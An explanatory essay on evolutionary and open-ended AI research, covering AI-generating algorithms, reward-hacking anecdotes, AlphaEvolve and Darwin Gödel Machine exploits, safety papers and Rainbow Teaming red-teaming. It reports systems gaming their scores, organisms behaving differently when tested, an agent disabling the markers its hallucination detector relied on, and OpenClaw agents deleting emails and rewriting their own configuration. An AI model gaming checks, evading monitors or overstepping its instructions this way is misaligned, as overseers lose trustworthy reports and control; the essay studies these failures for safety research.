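Researchers have demonstrated parts of each pillar separately. Architecture search works on standard tests, though people still choose the tests. Meta-learning has produced networks with useful learning abilities on limited sets of tasks. ANML, a method from Clune's group, learned 600 tasks in sequence without the usual severe forgetting. POET and OMNI-EPIC generated tasks that their agents could learn, and Enhanced POET's control experiments are strong evidence that the sequence of generated tasks mattered.

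None of these systems combined all three pillars. POET and the OMNI systems generated or selected tasks, but people had fixed the agents' architecture and learning algorithm. POET and OMNI-EPIC also trained a separate specialist for each task, and Faldor and colleagues offer no evidence that their agents can handle other tasks. A growing collection of solved tasks is therefore a poor measure of progress towards general AI, because the individual agents may not be getting more capable.

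### Recursive Superintelligence

In May 2026, Recursive Superintelligence, a company pursuing this programme, launched with $650 million in funding. The Next Web (2026) lists its founders as Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, and seven others, including Clune and Tim Rocktäschel, a former principal scientist at Google DeepMind. The company predicted in its launch statement that the fastest route to superintelligence will be AI that improves itself through "open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation" (quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*). GV, one of its main investors, describes the approach on its page *Recursive Superintelligence* as inspired by biological and cultural evolution.

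The aim has shifted since POET. Recursive wants AI to conduct the research that improves AI. In POET's terms, the environment is now a research problem and the agent is a system that runs experiments. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program, is an earlier example of this. Clune's *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* cites the 2019 proposal.

Computation remains a central constraint. Dina (2026) reports in *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal* that the company committed nearly two-thirds of its funding to computing from Amazon's cloud business in July, and called this the smallest such deal it would sign. In Amazon's announcement, Socher said that Recursive's automated research system had already outperformed years of human optimisation, and that this advantage would compound as the research loops ran on their own. That would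 be a real advance on generating obstacle courses, but improving a particular piece of AI research is a narrower achievement than building a system that repeatedly produces a better successor. The Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网 reported in October, in *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026), that investors had put more than $3 billion into self-improving AI within six months, and that no company had yet closed the self-improvement loop.

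## Reports of evolved systems exploiting their scores

Researchers who evolve robots, programs and artificial organisms have long told one another stories about systems that scored well in ways nobody intended. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected some of these in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32, with their contributors as co-authors. Most of the stories had never appeared in print, because researchers usually fix such a problem and report only the final experiment.

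Only some of the anecdotes describe evolution exploiting a software bug or a fitness function that failed to measure what the researcher wanted. Others describe legitimate solutions that were better than the researchers expected, or results that resembled living things, such as digital parasites.

### Falling instead of walking

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures, with walking as one goal. Each creature had a body of connected blocks and a small neural network that controlled its joints, and both the body and the network could mutate. A creature's fitness was its average speed over the ground during a life of ten simulated seconds.

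The first creatures Sims evolved became tall and rigid, and fell over. A tall body starts with a lot of potential energy, which turns into speed as it falls. A rigid pole ten metres tall moves its centre five metres sideways by toppling, which counts as an average speed of half a metre per second over ten seconds. Some creatures somersaulted to keep moving after they landed. Sims fixed the problem by giving each creature time to fall before the scoring began.

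Fixing a score can also create a new loophole. Peter Krcah later evolved similar creatures to jump, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced jumpers about 15 centimetres tall that rose about 7 centimetres, but others produced tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah then scored creatures by how high their lowest block rose. This ruled out the towers, but evolution produced creatures with a heavy head on a long thin pole. They kicked off, fell head first and swung their foot into the air, which scored nearly ten times as high as before.

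William Punch and physicists used evolution to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scoring them with the physicists' own model of the forces between atoms. Evolution put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected the model, evolution produced another impossible arrangement, and the researchers ended the collaboration.

### A fault in a simulator

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots that moved across simulated ground. Their simulator calculated the motion in short time steps. To save computation, it used longer steps for robots with fewer cells, on the assumption that small robots were more stable.

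Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells, which made the simulator's time steps very long. Within one step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back up, which gave the robots extra energy, so they vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground. To prevent this, Cheney and colleagues increased the damping on contact with the ground, set a larger minimum size for the robots, and changed how the simulator chose its time steps.

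Rewarding movement was reasonable here. The error was in the simulated physics, so a better description of the goal would not have helped. Watching the robots move revealed the problem at once, which is why Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to look at their simulated solutions regularly instead of relying on the scores.

### Organisms that behaved differently when tested

Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. They had no fitness function, but those that copied themselves faster left more descendants. An organism could speed up its copying by performing certain computational tasks. Ofria wanted to study how organisms adapt to high mutation rates, so he tried to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster.

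Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying speeds stayed constant for a while and then began to rise anyway.

The test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied quickly in the normal environment. Ofria replaced the fixed inputs with random ones drawn from the same distribution as in the normal environment, so that the inputs no longer revealed which environment the organisms were in.

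This helped, but speeds still rose. The organisms performed the useful tasks only some of the time, at random. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of not performing it during the test. Since the system tested only new mutants, an organism that slipped through could make exact copies of itself without another test. Ofria solved the problem by dropping the separate test and instead tracking copying speeds along each line of descent in the normal environment. The system deleted any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

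The organisms did not need to understand that they were being tested. Mutations produced organisms that responded to the inputs in many different ways, and those that copied quickly during the test were removed, so the only fast copiers left were the ones the test had failed to detect. Any training process that repeatedly removes bad behaviour with an imperfect test could have this effect, whether it uses mutation or gradients, as long as it can produce behaviour that differs between the test and normal use. However, these organisms were short programs, so the case does not show how easily a neural network would learn the same thing.

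### A bug in an Atari game

The anecdote closest to modern neuroevolution involves Q\*bert, an Atari game in which the player hops between platforms. A team at the University of Freiburg used an evolution strategy to train a neural network to play it, with the game score as the fitness function.

The network exploited two bugs. In one solution, it lured an enemy into jumping off the platforms with the player. The game awarded points for killing the enemy but did not count the player's death as a lost life, so the network could repeat this until the time limit. In the other, it completed the first level in a particular sequence, after which the game did not advance to the next level. The platforms started to blink and the score rose rapidly while the player moved around with no apparent aim. The score counter could show at most 99,999 and rolled over many times. This exploit raised the record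 from around 24,000 points to nearly a million.

The first bug was already known, but the second was new even to the game's original developers, though they had worked on a different version. The Freiburg team used the game's standard score, so a researcher could run into this problem without designing a reward.

### Programs that filled up with junk

One effect in the collection comes from mutation rather than a flaw in the score. Researchers who evolved computer programs in the 1990s found that the programs kept growing until they were too slow to test. Much of the code could be deleted without changing the programs' behaviour.

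The useless code protected a program's offspring from harmful changes. Suppose a program has ten instructions, all necessary, and each offspring has one randomly chosen instruction changed, so the change always hits a necessary one. If the program also has 90 useless instructions, the change hits a necessary one only 10% of the time. The larger program scores no better than the smaller one, but far more of its offspring work as well as their parent, so its descendants spread.

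In a related experiment, the mutation rate could itself evolve, and it fell to zero. Most mutations are harmful in the short run, so lineages with fewer mutations did better, but they also stopped improving. Correcting the fitness function would not prevent either result. Ordinary gradient training does not produce mutated offspring, so it does not create this pressure. In both experiments, though, the damage was that the search itself slowed or stopped.

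### How AlphaEvolve works

Evolved programs were exploiting their tests long before language models could write code. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolution, scored each candidate by how many tests it passed. For a sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which were stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every program in the population a perfect score.

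AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system, replaces random mutations with changes written by a language model. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the process. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that turns each candidate's results into one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It takes a parent program from its database, along with other earlier programs to serve as inspiration.
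2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, together with instructions and information about the problem.
3. A language model writes changes to the parent, usually as pieces of old code with their replacements.
4. AlphaEvolve runs the changed program and scores it. The user can arrange for easy tests to come first, so that only promising programs reach the expensive ones.
5. It stores the new program and its scores in the database.

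The database keeps more than the top scorers so that the model has different ideas to build on. Its design is based partly on MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate of each of many kinds, and on methods that divide a population into separate "islands".

The system's best-known early result was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method had needed 49 since 1969. The evaluation function rounded each number in a solution to the nearest integer or half-integer before scoring it, so that only an exact solution, not a very close approximation, could get full credit.

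### Mathematicians who used it

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team at Google DeepMind, describes how 11 mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe used AlphaEvolve over three months. They ran more than 2,300 experiments on problems of their own choosing, and several published papers on what they found. The paper calls reward hacking a "frequent failure pattern". One participant said that when a run seemed to be going well, often "it was cheating".

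In one case, AlphaEvolve wrote a program that defined a new type of list with its own definition of "length". AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, but the function has to examine whatever the program returns. Suppose the function awards one point per item in a list and relies on the length the list reports. A list with three items could then report a length of a million, and the function would give the wrong score despite running exactly as written. A user could prevent this by copying the items into an ordinary list and counting them there.

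Bäuerle and colleagues also gave the participants a critique agent, a language model with instructions that describe common exploits. It examined each experiment's set-up, including the user's evaluation function, before the full search began, and was good at finding familiar weaknesses. New exploits still commonly appeared during the search, when AlphaEvolve wrote thousands of programs that the agent had not checked.

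Bäuerle and colleagues kept records of all the experiments but do not report what share involved an exploit. A percentage would be hard to interpret anyway. Participants often stopped an experiment when they saw something wrong, changed the evaluation function and started again, so one difficult problem could account for many failed experiments. Georgiev and colleagues also give no rate in their report on AlphaEvolve. Besides the loopholes in discrete checks, they mention programs that exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models.

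### Counting exploits in logged runs

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM Research (2026) examined 600 runs of three systems similar to AlphaEvolve. Each system ran 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 iterations per run. On three of the five tasks, the scoring program accepted candidates that skipped most of the work.

One task was to schedule 300 database transactions so that they finished quickly. The highest-scoring program scheduled only three of them, and scored five times as high as the best of a set of programs that the same language model had written independently, without evolution. When Oved and colleagues required every program to schedule all 300, the advantage of the system that produced this program fell from 5.06 times to 1.02 times. Another system's advantage fell from 1.14 to 1.02. In all 40 runs of the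 remaining system, the best program scheduled every transaction, so the same task, model and flawed score did not always lead to an exploit.

The runs also show how selection spreads an exploit once a language model has written it. In the worst run on this task, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the same score. A program that scores far above the rest is repeatedly chosen as a parent and shown to the language model as an example of success. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one such program can make the rest of a search useless. In its system, Vesper, a second AI agent reads each program that passes evaluation, and suspected exploits cannot become parents.

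An exploit can also displace a legitimate solution. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules about which parts of a text a language model should keep in its limited working memory. The evaluation function did not check whether a program had kept the permitted number of items, and evolution exploited this twice. One search found a legitimate program at iteration 1,073 but later discarded it, and by iteration 1,264 the top-scoring program was an exploit. The researchers reported the earlier program as their result. For the other exploit, they added a line that checks the number of items, then corrected the evolved programs and retested them.

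Both cases involve missing checks that are easy to state afterwards: whether the program scheduled all the transactions, and whether it kept the permitted number of items. Other exploits are harder to find. In a task on sending data cheaply between cloud servers, the scoring program calculated costs from network data that the candidate had submitted. A candidate could deliver all the data and still report a fraction of the true cost. Rescoring the candidate gave the same wrong cost, so Oved and colleagues had to compare the network data it submitted with the real network.

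### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which changes programs that solve a user's problem, the Darwin Gödel Machine changes the program that makes the changes. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named the system after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the new version is better. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version instead.

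It starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. The agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system keeps this agent and its descendants in an archive and picks one as a parent in each iteration. Agents with higher scores and fewer working offspring are more likely to be picked, but every agent in the archive has some chance. The parent examines records of its attempts at the benchmark, proposes an improvement, and writes it into a copy of its own code.

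The new agent first tries ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and the strongest agents get another 140. Every agent that still runs and can edit code goes into the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. An unsuccessful change can make a later successful one possible. In the main run, the best agent's lineage included two drops in score.

After 80 iterations, the system solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software, up from 20.0% at the start. This 2025 result used a language model that is now old. The improvements included more precise editing tools and a procedure that makes several attempts at a task and picks the best. The system could not change the language model's weights or the rules for choosing parents, so it evolved only the code around the neural network.

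Other tests make it unlikely that the evolved agent's higher benchmark score came from an exploit. When Zhang and colleagues gave the agents a newer language model, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The evolved agent also solved 28.9% of the tasks in Polyglot, a programming benchmark that wasn't used in its evolution, compared with 14.2% for the original. An exploit that depended on the details of SWE-bench would not have carried over to Polyglot.

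### A perfect score without a repair

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to repair a fault in the agents. During long tasks, the language model sometimes wrote that it had run a tool when it hadn't, and even made up successful test results. The researchers scored each agent from 0 to 2 by how well it avoided this. Their detector relied on markers that the agent's code recorded whenever it used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool's output.

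Over 150 iterations, the search produced an agent that scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem, for example by removing false reports of tool use from the model's text. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, without fixing the fault. It had stopped recording the markers, despite being instructed not to change them, so the detector found nothing. Selection by score would have favoured this agent over the one that had made a real improvement.

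The agents could not see the detector while they rewrote themselves. Zhang and colleagues report that such exploits were more frequent when the detector was visible, but give no figures. Hiding the detector did not stop the exploit, because the agents could still change the code that produced the markers the detector needed. The redefined list in AlphaEvolve similarly changed the information used by an evaluation function that could not itself be edited. A safer design would record tool use in a separate program that the agent cannot edit.

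The researchers could trace the perfect score to a particular edit because the archive contained every agent's ancestors and the exact changes to their code. Gradient training leaves no such readable record, since each step slightly changes millions or billions of numbers. Evolving the weights of a large network would not leave one either, so this advantage comes from evolving code.

### Why the anecdotes give no rate

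The anecdotes are case reports, so they prove that evolution can exploit a score but not how often it does. That is enough to support a safety paper's claim that goals are hard to specify. But fifty exploits could come from 100 projects or from 10,000, and a collection of the best stories would look the same in either case.

Lehman and colleagues think badly specified fitness functions are probably the most common reason digital evolution surprises researchers. They base this on experience and suggest a survey to measure how often surprises occur. Their collection can't show that evolution is more prone to exploits than gradient training, because they asked only people who work with evolution.

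The missing cases could push an estimate in either direction. People remember and submit dramatic stories, which makes exploits seem more common than they are. But an exploit that raises the score slightly is harder to spot than a robot that vibrates across the floor, and it can pass for progress. In the cloud-server task, for example, removing one exploit reduced a system's apparent advantage only from 8% to 5%. Without the audit, people would have had little reason to suspect the 8% figure.

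### A boat that went in circles

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a case from gradient-based reinforcement learning that closely resembles the evolutionary ones. An agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. People play it to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course.

The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players. OpenAI had assumed that the score reflected success in the race, much as Sims had assumed that speed reflected walking.

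DeepMind (2020) explains the failure as a problem of reward shaping, which means giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal. Such rewards can change which behaviour scores best unless they are potential-based, meaning that the designer gives every position a value and rewards the agent for the change in value at each move. If the value is the distance along the course, a boat gains 5 points by moving from 40 to 45 and loses them by returning to 40, so going in circles earns nothing. The targets in CoastRunners gave points every time the boat hit them, so circling scored higher than finishing.

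Circling scored higher, so an evolutionary method could have found it too. The boat race is evidence that exploits of this kind are not limited to evolution. It does not show that evolution and reinforcement learning find them equally often, because OpenAI did not evolve an agent on the same game.

The Q\*bert result is a slight hint of a difference between evolved and gradient-trained systems. The previous record of about 24,000 points suggests that earlier agents, including those trained by gradients, had not exploited the bug that produced nearly a million. But those agents had different amounts of training and explored the game differently, and finding the bug required an unusual sequence of moves, so luck may have mattered a great deal. The conciseness test on language models compares the two methods more directly, and only the gradient-trained models found the exploit in that test.

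## What evolution researchers wrote about safety

Evolution researchers knew these exploits well, but the papers that introduced their best-known methods do not treat them as a safety problem. Stanley and Miikkulainen used a fitness function that stopped networks from balancing the poles by shaking the cart, but they explain it only as a way to make the networks work out the missing velocities. They planned to use NEAT for networks that compete with each other or combine two skills, such as dribbling and shooting a ball. Salimans and colleagues planned to try evolution strategies on learning to learn and on low-precision networks, and they do not discuss safety either, although OpenAI had described the circling boat the year before. Researchers at Uber AI, the company that had produced POET, published longer discussions of safety in 2019 and 2020.

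### A search that might succeed without warning

The safety and ethics section of Clune's proposal for AI-generating algorithms covers the dangers this approach adds, not whether anyone should build general AI. The largest, in Clune's view, is that the goal is a runaway process that creates intelligence greater than our own. An AI-generating algorithm needs several ingredients at once, and it may do little of interest until somebody adds the last one. The same amount of computation that had achieved almost nothing before could then start an open-ended process, and the scientist who ran the experiment might find out only afterwards. Clune thought this unlikely to happen soon and expected to see signs of progress first, but did not rule out a sudden jump.

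This argument is about what could happen, and no experiment supports it. Enhanced POET, the closest system with published measurements, showed no jump, but it generated only obstacle courses, so its results are weak evidence about a system with all of Clune's ingredients.

Clune also expects an AI produced this way to be less likely to share our values, because its designers have less control than people who build a system piece by piece. The settings that work best might even be the most dangerous. If a researcher copied the competition found in nature, the agents could become violent or deceptive because those traits help them survive in the simulation, and the researcher might not notice that the rules encouraged this. If people came to believe that fierce competition was the fastest way to general AI, some organisations would have a reason to use it despite the risk.

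This is the most useful part of Clune's discussion because it connects an agent's values to the world in which it learns, which designers can choose. The same point applies to agents trained with gradients instead of mutation, which would also earn more reward in that world by deceiving each other.

The argument about understanding is weaker. Clune expects people to know more about a system they assembled themselves, but concedes that neural networks were already so hard to understand that an even larger black box might make no difference. The comparison has weakened further since 2019, because the most capable AI systems are now language models, and nobody designed their inner workings piece by piece either.

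One of Clune's concerns is that the simulated agents themselves might suffer. Evolution on Earth caused an enormous amount of animal suffering on the way to human intelligence, and a program that imitates it could do the same if its agents can feel pain. Clune asks whether researchers should ban such algorithms and how to weigh the agents' suffering against the benefits of general AI, but does not offer an answer. Whether an AI can feel anything is a question for every way of building AI, but suffering over many generations of agents is a problem more specific to evolutionary search.

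Clune knew that describing a faster and more dangerous route might encourage people to take it, and had discussed this at length with people who thought the idea should stay private. Clune published the idea because technology has usually done more good than harm, society can prepare better for a risk it knows about, and people would probably take the fastest route anyway.

### An evolved robot in an office

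Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, starts from five safety problems that Dario Amodei and colleagues had described in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), using the example of a robot that cleans an office. Lehman goes through each problem as it might arise if evolution had produced the robot's controller.

| Problem | What the robot might do | A remedy Lehman suggests |
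|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase on its way to a mess | Let people help choose which robots reproduce |
| Reward hacking | Make new messes so that it can clean them up | Use human judgement or demonstrations instead of a fixed formula |
| Scalable oversight | Hide dirt under a rug from a person who only glances at the room | Train a model to estimate fitness and to pick which robots need an expensive check |
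| Safe exploration | Break vases while it learns not to | Look for controllers that still behave safely after a mutation |
| Distributional shift | Act inappropriately when it meets something absent from its training | Change the training environments over time and count serious failures |

Lehman explains why these problems, which were not new, seldom appeared in published work on evolution. The simulated worlds contain little that the task does not need. A wheeled robot in a maze may have only walls and a light switch around it, so it cannot break anything valuable. Researchers also often tested robots in the same situations they had evolved in, though NEAT's test from 625 other starting positions was an exception. The lack of reported accidents is therefore poor evidence that an evolved robot would be safe in a real office.

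Safe exploration is the problem most closely tied to how evolution works. An evolutionary method explores by changing the controller, and a mutated copy of a safe controller may not be safe. In some robot tasks, most mutations ruin the behaviour. A fitness function that correctly penalises broken vases does not prevent the first breakage, because selection acts only after a robot has broken one. Lehman points to methods that find controllers that tolerate mutation better, including the evolution strategy whose simulated walkers coped best with added noise. But that tolerance would have to cover safety as well as reward, because a mutated walker could keep its speed and still start hitting furniture.

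Oversight is also technically difficult for evolutionary methods. Amodei and colleagues had suggested giving an agent its reward for only some of its actions and letting it learn when to ask for more. But most evolutionary methods give one score for a robot's whole trial, so there are no rewards for individual actions that could be withheld. Lehman proposes training a separate model to predict reward from what the robot senses and does, and using the predictions as the robot's fitness score. Evolution could exploit errors in that model.

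Lehman proposes human choice as the remedy for nearly all five problems. The main obstacle, as Lehman acknowledges, is that people get tired. An evolution run can produce many thousands of robots, and judging a robot takes longer than judging a picture on Picbreeder. A model that imitates people's choices would save work, but evolution would again rely on an imperfect score.

Lehman's best suggestion was to use evolution to test other systems. Quality-diversity algorithms search for many different high-scoring candidates instead of a single best one. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Clune had used one to evolve, in a single run, a varied set of images that an image-recognition network confidently misidentified. Lehman proposed evolving situations in which a robot's controller fails, or using POET's obstacle courses as a set of tests. Evolution produces only the tests, so developers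 can train the system being tested by any method.

Lehman leaves open whether evolution raises its own safety concerns. It might, either because it does not formally follow a gradient or because some evolutionary methods keep branching out and never optimise one stated objective. If so, the research plans safety researchers had made for ordinary machine learning might not cover it.

### Creativity and control

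In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) considered whether a search's tendency to branch out causes safety problems. They count gradient-based systems as open-ended too, so their discussion isn't limited to evolution. They ask whether a designer can restrict an open-ended search enough to make its results safe without losing the creativity that makes it useful.

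They distinguish three things a search can pursue. The *ideal objective* is what the experimenter wants, including that nobody gets hurt. The *explicit incentives* are the rewards or selection rules the experimenter programs. The *agent incentives* are the goals a learning agent acquires.

In ordinary training, experimenters usually program a direct reward for what they want, such as accuracy in an image classifier. In open-ended search, the reward is often a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to the desired result. A researcher who hopes for a helpful general intelligence might reward simulated creatures only for surviving and reproducing, not for being helpful or intelligent. The creatures may then acquire goals of their own, as humans acquired hunger. Hunger kept our ancestors alive, but Ecoffet and colleagues note that obesity and drug addiction now kill more people in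 rich countries than starvation does.

They adapted these categories from earlier safety work, including a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on systems that learn objectives of their own. They added an emphasis on indirectness, their term for the gap between the ideal objective and the programmed incentives. Someone who designs an open-ended search is like a regulator who sets rules for companies but does not choose what they invent.

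Ecoffet and colleagues' most unusual argument is that it can be good for an agent to depart from its incentives. Evolution did not directly select for using contraception, making art or building institutions for justice, but people do all three. The researchers write that nearly everything of moral worth comes from people going beyond the drive to reproduce. They therefore see a basic tension between open-ended search and much safety research, which tries to keep an AI's goals tied to the objective its designers gave it.

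The example is less reassuring than it sounds, because we are judging human values by those same values. A designer who had wanted only reproduction would regard contraception as a failure. The argument gives no reason to expect that an AI that departed from its incentives would move towards what people value. Ecoffet and colleagues recognise that this may depend partly on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. If it is correct, capable agents might be more likely to reach the same moral conclusions as we do. Few safety plans could rely on this, since philosophers still disagree about moral realism.

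The experiments they propose are more practical, because they can use small and harmless systems:

- **Replaying a search.** Stop an open-ended search partway, make several copies, and continue each with different random numbers. If the copies reach similar results, the outcome was fairly predictable from the point where they separated.
- **Avoiding unwanted results.** Give a search one list of wanted results and one of unwanted results. It should find good examples of everything on the first list without ever finding a good example of anything on the second.
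- **Changing the physics.** Train POET's walkers in one simulator and test them in a more realistic one, as a cheap substitute for building real robots.

Ecoffet and colleagues discuss mixed examples from nature. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, so people can sometimes steer what evolution has made. But the cane toads that people released in Australia severely damaged wildlife and did not affect the problem they were meant to solve. The researchers make few confident recommendations, citing a lack of evidence.

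### Why approval may not last

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues expressed part of this problem mathematically in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2026). They had released an earlier version in 2025. They were mainly concerned with agents built on language models.

They adopt a definition of open-endedness from a 2024 paper by Hughes and colleagues. A system produces a series of artifacts A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, which might be programs, strategies or scientific results. An observer who has seen the artifacts up to time t uses them to predict later ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

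- **Novelty.** If the observer stops learning at any time t, there will always be later artifacts that are harder to predict than earlier ones.
- **Learnability.** An observer who has seen more of the series predicts later artifacts better.

Random noise on a television screen fails the learnability condition, because watching more of it does not help anyone predict it.

Sheth and colleagues then define the estimated risk of an artifact A as

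Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ]

where h(A) is the harm the artifact does, Mₜ is what the observer has learned by time t, and E is the average over what the observer thinks could happen. The observer approves an artifact if its estimated risk is no higher than a threshold ε. Approval fails as a guarantee if there are two later artifacts, the first made at time t′ and the second at a still later time t\*, for which

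Rₜ(A at t′) ≤ ε and Rₜ(A at t\*) > ε

Suppose a system designs chemicals and the threshold is 1 on some scale of harm. In January, an inspector estimates a risk of 0.2 for February's designs and 3 for December's. Approving the February designs does not make the December ones safe.

However, the formula does not quite capture the danger. Both estimates use January's knowledge, so this inspector already expects trouble in December and can stop the system in time. It would be worse if the inspector estimated 0.2 for the December designs when their true expected harm was 3, yet under the formula, approval would not have failed. A better formula would compare the inspector's estimate with the true expected harm.

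Novelty makes such a mistake more likely because the inspector cannot predict the December designs well. But a system that invented new chess problems forever could meet both conditions without hurting anyone. When Sheth and colleagues apply a similar formula to alignment, they say that the failure does not follow from novelty and learnability alone.

Their practical point, that testing what a system makes today is not the same as testing the system, still holds. The problem resembles distributional shift, except that the system itself keeps producing the unfamiliar cases, even if the world around it stays the same. Learnability is a partial remedy, because an inspector who keeps studying the artifacts can renew or withdraw approval. That works only if the inspector can learn enough from harmless artifacts before a harmful one appears. Sheth and colleagues therefore suggest limiting how much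 each artifact may differ from the last, and using lightweight monitors that check everything and pass doubtful cases to more resource-intensive ones. POET's small mutations have a similar effect, since an inspector would see many intermediate courses before a very hard one.

### Alignment without a fixed objective

Sheth and colleagues also claim that alignment is a different kind of problem for open-ended AI. Usually the designer states an objective, and alignment fails if the objective is wrong or if the system learns a different one. They argue that an open-ended system has no fixed objective to compare its behaviour against, and that its values come from the whole process and can change as the process continues.

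This is only partly true of the systems that exist. POET has no final goal, but its programmers wrote a fixed reward for walking and fixed rules for admitting new courses. The Darwin Gödel Machine chose its agents by their scores on a benchmark. In both cases a researcher can examine the rules and ask what kind of agent they favour. The claim fits OMNI-EPIC better, since a language model writes a new reward for every task, though people still wrote the model's instructions. These systems lack a score for whether the search as a whole is heading somewhere its designers would want. Ecoffet and colleagues had already called this gap indirectness.

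Sheth and colleagues cite reports about OpenClaw, an autonomous AI agent, as early signs of trouble. In one case, the agent had been told to ask before acting, but it lost that instruction when the software condensed its working memory, and it began deleting the user's emails. In another, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. The deleted emails are an ordinary memory failure and have little to do with novelty. The configuration file is a better example because the agent altered the text that was supposed to guide it. Neither agent was fully open-ended, and two incidents cannot show how common such failures are.

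They also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must make the third worse. They give examples but no proof. The claim is plausible for a system that is already well designed, but a badly designed one can often be made safer with almost no loss of speed or novelty, for example by moving a detector's records out of reach of the agents it monitors.

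### Clune's reasons for building it anyway

In 2026, after co-founding Recursive Superintelligence, Clune published *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He writes that he has lost sleep over the question for more than a decade and has advised governments and safety organisations on AI risks, and he gives three reasons for going ahead.

One of Clune's arguments is that the benefits of superintelligence are likely to outweigh the risks. Clune expects it to be able to cure all diseases, create abundance without further damage to nature, and give everyone a nearly free personal education, but does not estimate the risks. The argument also compares having superintelligence with not having it, although developers can choose between ways of building it. In 2019 Clune had called research on AI-generating algorithms more dangerous than the manual path. If both paths led to the same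 cures, the cures would be a reason to take the more dangerous path only if it was sufficiently faster. Getting the cures sooner would save many lives, but whether that justifies the added danger depends on estimates that Clune does not give.

Another reason is that humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should be among those who do it. The 2019 paper included a more cautious form of this argument ("if it is inevitable"). But even if the technology is inevitable, a company with $650 million can affect when and how it is built. If safety research needs time, building the technology sooner does harm even if nobody could have prevented it from being built eventually. The strongest reply is that developers have a say in how a system is built and can study it before anyone else. How much this is worth depends on what they would do if they found a serious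 danger. Clune promises that Recursive will prioritise safety and expand that work "as needed", but names no result that would make the company stop.

The remaining reason is that open-ended algorithms can themselves make AI safer. Clune gives three examples by people now at Recursive: Rainbow Teaming, Automated Capability Discovery and Foundation Model Self-Play. These methods automatically search for surprising abilities and weaknesses in AI models, so that developers can understand and correct the weaknesses.

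### Breeding prompts that break a model

The best-documented practical result of these ideas is Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), a method for finding prompts that make language models give unsafe answers. Companies do this kind of testing, called red teaming, to fix a model before somebody abuses it. Earlier automatic methods tended to find many versions of the same attack, or needed a person to write each harmful request.

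The method is a form of MAP-Elites, the quality-diversity algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015. It keeps prompts in a grid with ten kinds of risk, such as criminal planning or self-harm, along one side and ten styles of attack, such as role play or misspellings, along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. The program then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a prompt at random from the grid, and a different cell to improve. It favours cells whose present prompts work badly.
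2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's risk, then rewrites it again to fit the style of attack. The program discards the result if it is too similar to the original.
3. The target model answers the new prompt.
4. Another language model, the judge, compares this answer with the target's answer to the prompt already in the cell, and decides which is less safe. It votes several times, and the program swaps the order of the answers so that their position does not influence the result.
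5. The prompt that produced the less safe answer gets the cell.

Samvelyan and colleagues had the judge compare answers rather than score each one. With scores, the search might find prompts that exploited flaws in the scoring, and once a prompt had the highest possible score, a better one could not outscore it. They also note that language models agree with people more often when comparing two answers than when grading one.

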